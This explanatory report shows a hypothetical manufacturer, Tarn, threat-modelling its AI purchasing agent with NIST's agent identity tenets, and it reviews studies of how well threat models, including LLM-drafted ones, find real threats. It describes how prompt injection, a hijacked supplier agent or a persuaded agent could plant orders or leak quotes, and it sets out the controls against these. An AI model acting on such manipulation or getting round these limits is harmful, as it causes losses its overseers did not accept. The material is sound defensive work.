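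This rule forces a review, but the reviewer can still miss things. Someone who planted small orders for ordinary parts might go unnoticed for months, and the $60,000 figure would be wrong. A monthly limit of $220,000 helps. Normal spending is about $189,000 in a month with 21 working days, so bad orders can reach only about $31,000 before they crowd out real ones and the factory runs short of parts.

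Shutting the agent down also takes more than switching off its server. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May pointed out that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services. Under Tarn's procedure, the IT desk first disables the agent's account in the ordering system and cancels any queued orders. Staff then contact suppliers about orders already sent.

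### From a concept paper to ten tenets

Tarn chooses the remaining protections using ten design principles from *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026. The principles come from a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from products that companies can already buy.

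The project began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Its questions to companies covered how they identify agents, grant them authority, log their actions and limit the damage from prompt injection. One question is exactly Tarn's difficulty: how can an organisation give an agent "least privilege", meaning only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do?

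Comments closed on 2 April. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports around 650 e-mailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. In August, NIST published the blog post warning about orphaned credentials, which drew on those comments to criticise shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access and excessive requests for approval. NIST then published a summary of the comments, followed by the tenets.

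The next steps are demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series with example designs, build details and lessons from the laboratory. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments continuously instead of setting another deadline, so Tarn should expect the advice to change.

### Matching protections to threats

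Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets, combining some of them. The first column below follows that summary, and the other two apply it to Tarn.

| What the tenets ask for | What Tarn does | Threats it answers |
|---|---|---|
| An accountable identity for the agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Gives the agent its own account | Stolen key, borrowed authority |
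| A link back to whoever launched the agent | Keeps an ownership record and compares it with the staff list every month | Missing owner |
| Delegation | Attaches the requesting employee's identity to each order, using token exchange | Borrowed authority |
| Minimal access | Shows the agent one supplier's quotes per negotiation and bars it from editing supplier records | Leaked quote, false bank details |
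| Temporary, revocable access | Uses credentials that expire within an hour, and stops orders three days after the last review | Stolen key, missing owner |
| People involved when the stakes rise | Has a buyer approve any order outside a weekly list of routine parts and maximum prices | Planted order, wrong part |
| Permissions kept separate from what the agent decides to try, with deterministic access decisions | Has the ordering system apply the list and the spending limits | Planted order, borrowed authority |
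| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | Has the ordering system write the log and send a daily hash to Tarn's auditors | Altered log |

Several of these protections work only in combination. NIST's example is the confused deputy problem, and preventing it takes delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic decisions together. Suppose a warehouse worker asks the agent to order him a laptop. Without delegation, the ordering system can identify only the agent, which is allowed to buy things. If the agent held broad purchasing rights of its own, it could use those even after the system had identified the worker. If the purchasing rules were part of the agent's instructions, he might persuade the agent to make an exception. And if a language model decided whether to allow the order, he could keep rewording his request until one version worked, whereas a deterministic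 rule gives the same answer to the same request every time.

The delegation rule needs care because some of the agent's orders have no human requester. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, separates jobs for the business from tasks for one person. An agent doing a job for the business acts under its own identity, with permissions for that job. When it does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent may do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. Restocking the shelves is a job for the business. Buying the laptop is a task for the warehouse worker, who may not buy anything, so the system refuses the order.

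Credentials also need protection beyond a short lifetime. Tarn uses a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to the agent's requests. The agent never holds the credential, so an intruder who reads files on its server finds no key to steal. Thakker warns that a proxy which adds credentials to *any* request is a confused deputy, and that storing the secret on the agent's own machine only moves it. Tarn runs the proxy on a different machine and lets it contact only the ordering system. An intruder who takes full control of the agent's server can still send orders through the proxy, up to the spending limits.

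The tenets help least when the agent orders the wrong part. According to Biometric Update, they address impersonation, privilege creep (permissions that build up over time), stolen credentials and prompt injection. An agent that picks a cheap seal with a six-week delivery time has used its own identity and stayed within its permissions. The weekly list catches unfamiliar parts but not a slow supplier of familiar ones, so Tarn adds a rule in ordinary code. When less than two weeks' stock of a part remains, the system orders it from the usual supplier without waiting for the agent to find a better price.

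The tenets have wide support. Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed responses to a separate NIST request about agent security and found that the measures respondents asked for most often included deterministic enforcement, limited credentials and human oversight that increases with risk. But many of the companies that answer such requests sell identity products, and their agreement does not show how many losses the tenets would prevent. The tests in Agent Trust Infrastructure suggest that checks like these will help much more against impostors than against prompt injection.

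NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which represents people who work on identity systems, describes a similar gap, in which agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. Tarn can meet most of the demands because it controls its own ordering system, but a company that buys through a supplier's website could not add half of these rules.

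### The supplier's agent

The project does not cover Corrie's agent. The concept paper focused on agents inside a company, where they can be seen and controlled, and set aside "external agents from untrusted sources". Booth and colleagues left public-facing and individual agents for possible later work. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses too, but an agent that works for another business is not a consumer use.

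Tarn has some reason to trust Corrie, having bought bearings from it under contract for years. But the contract is with the company, and another customer could have misled Corrie's agent an hour ago. Tarn cannot give that agent an identity, narrow its permissions, read its log or cancel its credentials. It can only check what the agent sends and decide how much the conversation may affect.

Recognising the agent is the easiest part. Corrie can give Tarn a public key when they renew the contract, and Corrie's agent can sign each message. SpruceID (2026), an identity company that answered the concept paper, proposes that an agent's identity data should include the organisation that owns it and trace its authority back to a responsible legal person. Tarn would then know whom to call when a delivery goes wrong, but not whether anyone at Corrie had approved a 30% discount.

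For that reason, Tarn treats everything the sales agent writes as an unconfirmed quote. Before placing an order, Tarn's ordering system requests confirmation of the part number, price, quantity and delivery date, in fixed fields, from Corrie's ordering system. If the two systems can't communicate directly, a buyer phones Corrie. The confirmation keeps a mistaken or invented discount out of the order, though Corrie's system could still contain the wrong price.

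Tarn cannot tell from the messages whether someone has hijacked Corrie's agent, so it limits what a hijacked agent could learn. The copy of Tarn's agent that negotiates with Corrie receives only Tarn's requirements, a target price that a buyer has chosen, and Corrie's own past quotes. It has no access to the notes or mailbox that hold other suppliers' prices, so no message from Corrie can get it to reveal those prices. The target price can still reveal a rival's quote if the buyer copies it from one, so it is safer to set it from the budget.

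Corrie has the same problem when it receives an order. Unless it can see Tarn's internal limits, it can't tell whether Tarn's agent is allowed to order 5,000 bearings or has misread a request for 50. The companies could agree in their contract that neither is bound by an order above a certain size until a named person confirms it.

### What the protections cost

Each working day, about three orders fall outside the weekly list, and a buyer spends four minutes on each. Each of the other 22 takes about a minute to review, and preparing the list takes half an hour a week. That comes to 40 minutes a day, or 167 hours over 250 working days. If an hour of a buyer's time costs $60, Tarn spends about $10,000 a year on this work.

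The separate identity lowers the maximum loss by $190,000. If every failure reached the maximum, the protections would pay for themselves when the chance of a failure was above 5.3% a year. Many failures would be smaller, and one that stopped at $5,000 would cost the same under either design, so the true break-even point is higher. The calculation leaves out leaked quotes and all other losses that don't involve an order.

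Delay could easily cost more than the buyers' time. Suppose a part arrives late once a year because nobody approved the order over a long weekend, and assembly stops for a day at a cost of $12,000. The yearly cost then rises to $22,000 and the break-even chance to 11.6%, or about once in nine years. The automatic reorder rule makes such a stop less likely, but it can't help with a part that Tarn has never bought.

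Having a buyer approve all 25 orders would take 100 minutes a day and might make the approvals worse, because people who see too many harmless requests from an agent learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this problem to attackers who send someone login requests until the person approves one just to stop them. The weekly list resembles the approved "flight plans" that NIST mentions as one remedy, in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. Buyers can then concentrate on three orders a day but must trust the list for the rest.

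The agent also becomes less useful. It can no longer tell Corrie that a competitor is 5% cheaper, which a human buyer would do without thinking. It cannot correct an obvious typo in a supplier's address. On about 18 working days a year, Tarn needs more than $20,000 of parts, and the buyers must place the remaining orders themselves.

### Who accepts what remains

Someone now has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. That person should understand what Tarn could lose, have the power to say no, and be responsible for the budget or work that would suffer. The head of purchasing is the wrong person to accept the financial risk, because the agent makes the purchasing team look faster, but the finance director would have to explain any loss.

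| Threat | Residual risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted order | Up to $60,000 before shutdown, or more through small orders that reviewers miss | Finance director |
| Wrong part | A familiar part arrives late or faulty | Head of production |
| Leaked quote | The provider, or a buyer's careless target price, reveals a supplier's terms | Managing director, for Tarn's share only |
| False bank details | A convincing caller fools the accounts team | Finance director |
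| Borrowed authority | Someone uses a buyer's unlocked computer | Head of purchasing, up to $2,500; finance director above that |
| Stolen key | An intruder who controls the agent's server places orders within the limits | Finance director |
| Missing owner | A new owner accepts the role but never does the work | Managing director |
| Altered log | The log shows what the agent ordered but not why | Head of purchasing |

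The same spending limits cap losses from planted orders, borrowed authority and a stolen key, so the finance director is accepting a maximum loss of $60,000 for all three together, not $60,000 for each. The limits don't cover losses from false bank details. If the accounts team owed Corrie $40,000 for a month's bearings, it could send all of it to a thief in one payment. No limit on the agent would prevent that, so the accounts team phones a number already on file before changing any supplier's details.

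The managing director can accept the consequences for Tarn of a leaked quote, such as a legal claim or an angry supplier, but nobody at Tarn can accept the harm to the supplier on the supplier's behalf. Tarn therefore tells its suppliers that an agent reads their quotes, and gives them another address, whose messages the agent cannot open, for anything they would rather send to a person. Some suppliers will send everything there, so the agent will miss some good prices.

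An acceptance also needs an end date. The finance director's entry might read: "I accept a loss of up to $60,000 from planted orders until 1 June 2027, or until we change the model, the tools or the limits." The second condition is needed because an agent's capabilities can change while its level of trust and authority stays the same. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity organisation, warns of this "identity drift". If the provider replaces the model in March, the director's acceptance no longer covers the agent in use.

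Acceptance should come before the agent places its first real order. Similarly, under the incident practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October, organisations should start or resume a deployment only when their leaders are satisfied, according to National Law Review.

The finance director may not be. Tarn could lower the limit to $10,000 a day, which would reduce the maximum loss to $30,000. But with average spending of $9,000, the agent might reach that limit on 90 working days a year instead of 18, and the buyers would again have to place many of the orders themselves. Or she could keep the higher limit and require a review every working day, with no orders at weekends. That would cap the loss at $20,000 between reviews, provided the reviewer caught the bad orders, but the agent would stop whenever the buyers were too busy to do the review.

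## How can a defender tell whether a threat profile is any good?

Tarn's finance director can accept only the risks that someone has written down. If the team overlooked a threat, nobody has accepted it, and perhaps no limit applies to it. A defender therefore needs some idea of how often threat models are wrong and how much they miss. Researchers use two measures:

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

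recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that exist

A short list of obvious threats has high precision and low recall. Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because it requires a complete list of the real threats to compare against.

### People analysing ordinary software

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured both for 57 master's students who used STRIDE on a newspaper publishing system. The students drew a diagram of the system, worked through STRIDE's checklists and documented each threat they found. Experts then judged the results.

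| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Protections already in the system | None | Login and access controls |
| Average time per team | 25.1 person-hours | 73.75 person-hours |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Real threats missed | 64% | 69% |

The "real threats" here are the entries in STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the system, so a threat outside the catalogue doesn't count as missed. One unusual team also raised the average by finding 53 threats and missing only two, although it reported 15 incorrect ones. The other nine teams in the first two years found 29% on average.

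Teams that spent more time did not reliably find more correct threats, and the students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. They did worst on repudiation, where they reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones. This weakness is a problem when agents act under shared accounts.

The participants were students analysing ordinary software. Professionals may do better and agents may be harder to analyse, so the 64% is not an estimate of what a security team would miss in an agent. But the study is a good reason not to treat a team's confidence as evidence that its profile is complete.

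In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) studied industry practitioners. Those who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end, though they worked no faster. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. This modestly supports ranking assets before writing threat statements.

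### Language models that draft the analysis

Several groups now use language models to write first drafts of threat profiles, but they have trouble finding correct answers to score the drafts against. *Auspex* (2025) describes a drafting tool for JPMorgan Chase and a trial on eight of the bank's real systems. The bank's experts had already modelled all eight, but their practices varied too much for their work to serve as the standard.

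Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, get around this by using two applications with deliberate flaws. They compared Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE, with their own ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5 and published threat lists. ThreMoLIA's threats covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, while those from Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA covered all ten known flaws in one application's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool covered none of them.

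The score of 65 combines runs in which ThreMoLIA also received extra project documents. With only the diagrams and basic descriptions, it scored 53, which is the fairer comparison with 39. Adamov and colleagues measured only recall, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 100%. They were also testing their own product, which is a reason for caution because the monitor in the Owner-Harm study did far worse on other researchers' tests than on its developers' own.

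*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models could reproduce of expert-written threat models for 100 systems on Amazon's cloud. The best model's recall was 98.7% for STRIDE but 49.9% for ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques attackers use against ordinary computer systems. This is probably because STRIDE has six categories, while ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques. A model can score well on STRIDE by mentioning every category, which does little to help a defender choose a protection.

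LLM-based tools do less well when their output is compared with people's. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists by human novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, which used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, also found limits in the models' depth and reliability. The models suggested some plausible threats that were missing from the reference lists, so they may still be useful for checking a list that a person has already written.

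They may also do better when they ask questions. *threat modeling with llms*, on a personal blog, reports a small test on one AI newsletter application. A tool that interviewed the developer found 86% of the known threats, and 46% of its suggestions were correct. StrideGPT, an existing tool, found 43% of the threats, and 14% of its suggestions were correct. The test covered only one application and was run by the new tool's builder, but it is plausible that the interview helped, since developers know things that their diagrams leave out.

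Adamov and colleagues' banking application with AI support is the closest to a working agent of the systems described in these tests. *LLMs in DevSecOps*, a November 2026 review, includes only three studies of language models at the threat modelling stage and concludes that their results may not generalise. Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so current tools may well do better than these figures.

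### Demonstrations are weaker evidence

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) presents a threat-modelling system built for AI agents. The system adds a seventh category to STRIDE for agent-specific attacks. Three image-reading models examine a diagram of the agent, and a fourth merges their findings into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues say the system significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification.

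Their evidence does not support that. They trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 machine-generated diagrams, then showed training curves and examples of the output. One model's output listed one threat before training and three afterwards. They do not report precision, recall or a comparison with human analysts. They also see signs of overfitting in the curves, meaning the model may have learned its examples better than the general task.

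*ThreatForest* (2026) used a panel of language models to score machine-written attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways to cause a particular harm. A judge from a different model family agreed with the panel to within one grade 97.6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the judges could still overlook the same things as the model that drafted the trees.

### Four checks a team can make

A team can't measure its own recall directly, but it can look for signs that the profile is failing. Someone who did not write the profile should check it, because the students noticed little of what they had missed.

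In a good threat profile, every asset has an accountable person. The checker should contact each person named and ask what they would do if the asset were lost. At Anywhere Gas and Electric, the billing team might assume that IT looks after the agent's notes about customers, while IT assumes that the billing team does. The register would look complete because it contains a name, but nobody would be deciding how long to keep the notes.

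A defender can check whether every threat statement leads to a decision. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* gives each protection one of four statuses: implemented, in progress, identified, or "will not action", meaning the company accepts the risk. "Identified" means only that work has not started, so the entry also needs a person and a date. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description should point to the design flaw, propose a protection, explain why the threat matters and fit the particular system. If a statement fails these tests and nobody can improve it, the team should delete it.

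Do tests of the protections behave as the profile predicts? The team has to write the prediction first. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, show how to make one specific enough to be wrong. They modelled an OpenClaw agent that reads customers' e-mails, and considered a customer who tries to obtain other customers' data. The customer must both mislead the agent and get the data out, so the likelihood is

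*L* = min(max *M*, max *D*)

where *M* contains the likelihood of each way to mislead the agent and *D* the likelihood of each way to get data out. The customer will choose the easiest way to do each, but needs both to work. Blocking network access from the agent's command tool closed one way out. Because e-mail and chat remained open, max *D* did not change and the risk score stayed at 9, or "very high". Restricting e-mail recipients and cleaning links out of messages as well lowered the score to 3. The scores rest on expert judgement, but a team could test whether fake customer records still get out after each change.

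Tarn could similarly request $20,001 of orders in one day, and check that its agent stops when nobody has reviewed its orders for three days. A few attempts are enough to test fixed rules like these, but testing a prediction about the model's own behaviour may take hundreds. If a result contradicts the prediction, the team should correct the profile as well as the protection.

Public test suites can't replace these tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and Bray, 2026) sorts attacks on language models into a grid of four targets and six techniques, and finds that the three main suites cover at most a quarter of it. No standard test covers service disruption, so an agent could pass all three suites and still be easy to overload.

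A defender can test a threat profile by checking whether incidents match entries already in it. A match requires the same source, access and asset, because a vague entry like "someone misuses the agent" would match almost anything. If seven of a company's last ten incidents match, its profile might cover 70% of what goes wrong, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 40% to 90%. The estimate also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and rare disasters that haven't happened yet.

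A company with few incidents of its own can test its threat profile against other people's. The gym-booking assistant removed another customer from a waiting list. Tarn's profile has no entry for anything similar, though Tarn's agent might persuade Corrie's agent to hand over bearings already promised to someone else.

### When to reopen the profile

Six kinds of change should send the team back to the profile. Some tools look for changes by scanning the agent's code, but a scan will miss several of these:

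| Change | What may no longer be true | Would a code scan notice? |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Test results that depend on the model's behaviour | Not if the provider changes the model under the same name |
| New tool | The list of assets the agent can reach | Usually |
| New memory source | The list of people whose text can affect later work | Usually |
| New owner | Who answers for the agent and has accepted its risks | No |
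| New counterpart agent | Assumptions about who sends messages and who controls them | Only if the code names it |
| New permission | The largest possible loss | Not if an administrator grants it in another system |

The team does not need to start again each time. If the utility's payment processor introduces a new agent, the team can reread the statements that mention the processor and follow one refund request through the new arrangement. An annual review is still worthwhile, because new kinds of attack appear even when the agent stays the same.

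### Do agents change too fast for written profiles?

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, think that "threat model drift is the real enemy". Drift happens when people add tools or edit the agent's instructions without updating the threat model, so that it no longer describes the agent. They propose checking every code change with TITO, a program that compares the threats before and after the change, reports only the new ones, and can block the change if any of those are serious.

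Drift is a reasonable worry, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also warns that advances in AI may make today's threat models obsolete. But parts of a profile change slowly. The utility will still need to protect customers' bank statements after replacing the billing agent's model three times. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues designed their asset-based method so that a team could reuse its analysis as new attacks appear.

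TITO took about three seconds to scan a sample agent that has five tools, and it reported 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Leath and Huang do not compare the nine threats with a list of the agent's known flaws or with a human analysis of the same code, so we can't tell how many threats TITO missed or how many of the nine were wrong. They also say, without giving a measurement, that teams using TITO report a "measurable" change in developers' behaviour.

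None of the studies above compares a continuously updated threat model with a written one that a team revisits after important changes. Machine-generated threat models found more threats than one older automated tool did on two applications, but they did worse in the comparison with human experts. There is a good case for using continuous checking to notice changes, which is simpler than finding every threat.

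The utility could therefore use a scan to alert the team to code changes, and have managers report new owners and counterpart agents. If the billing agent changed three times a month, repeating a 25-hour analysis after every change would take 900 hours a year, while spending an hour each time on the affected statements would take 36. The team could also ask a language model what the team had overlooked, but someone would need to check each suggestion before it enters the profile, since even the tool that interviewed its developer was wrong more often than right.
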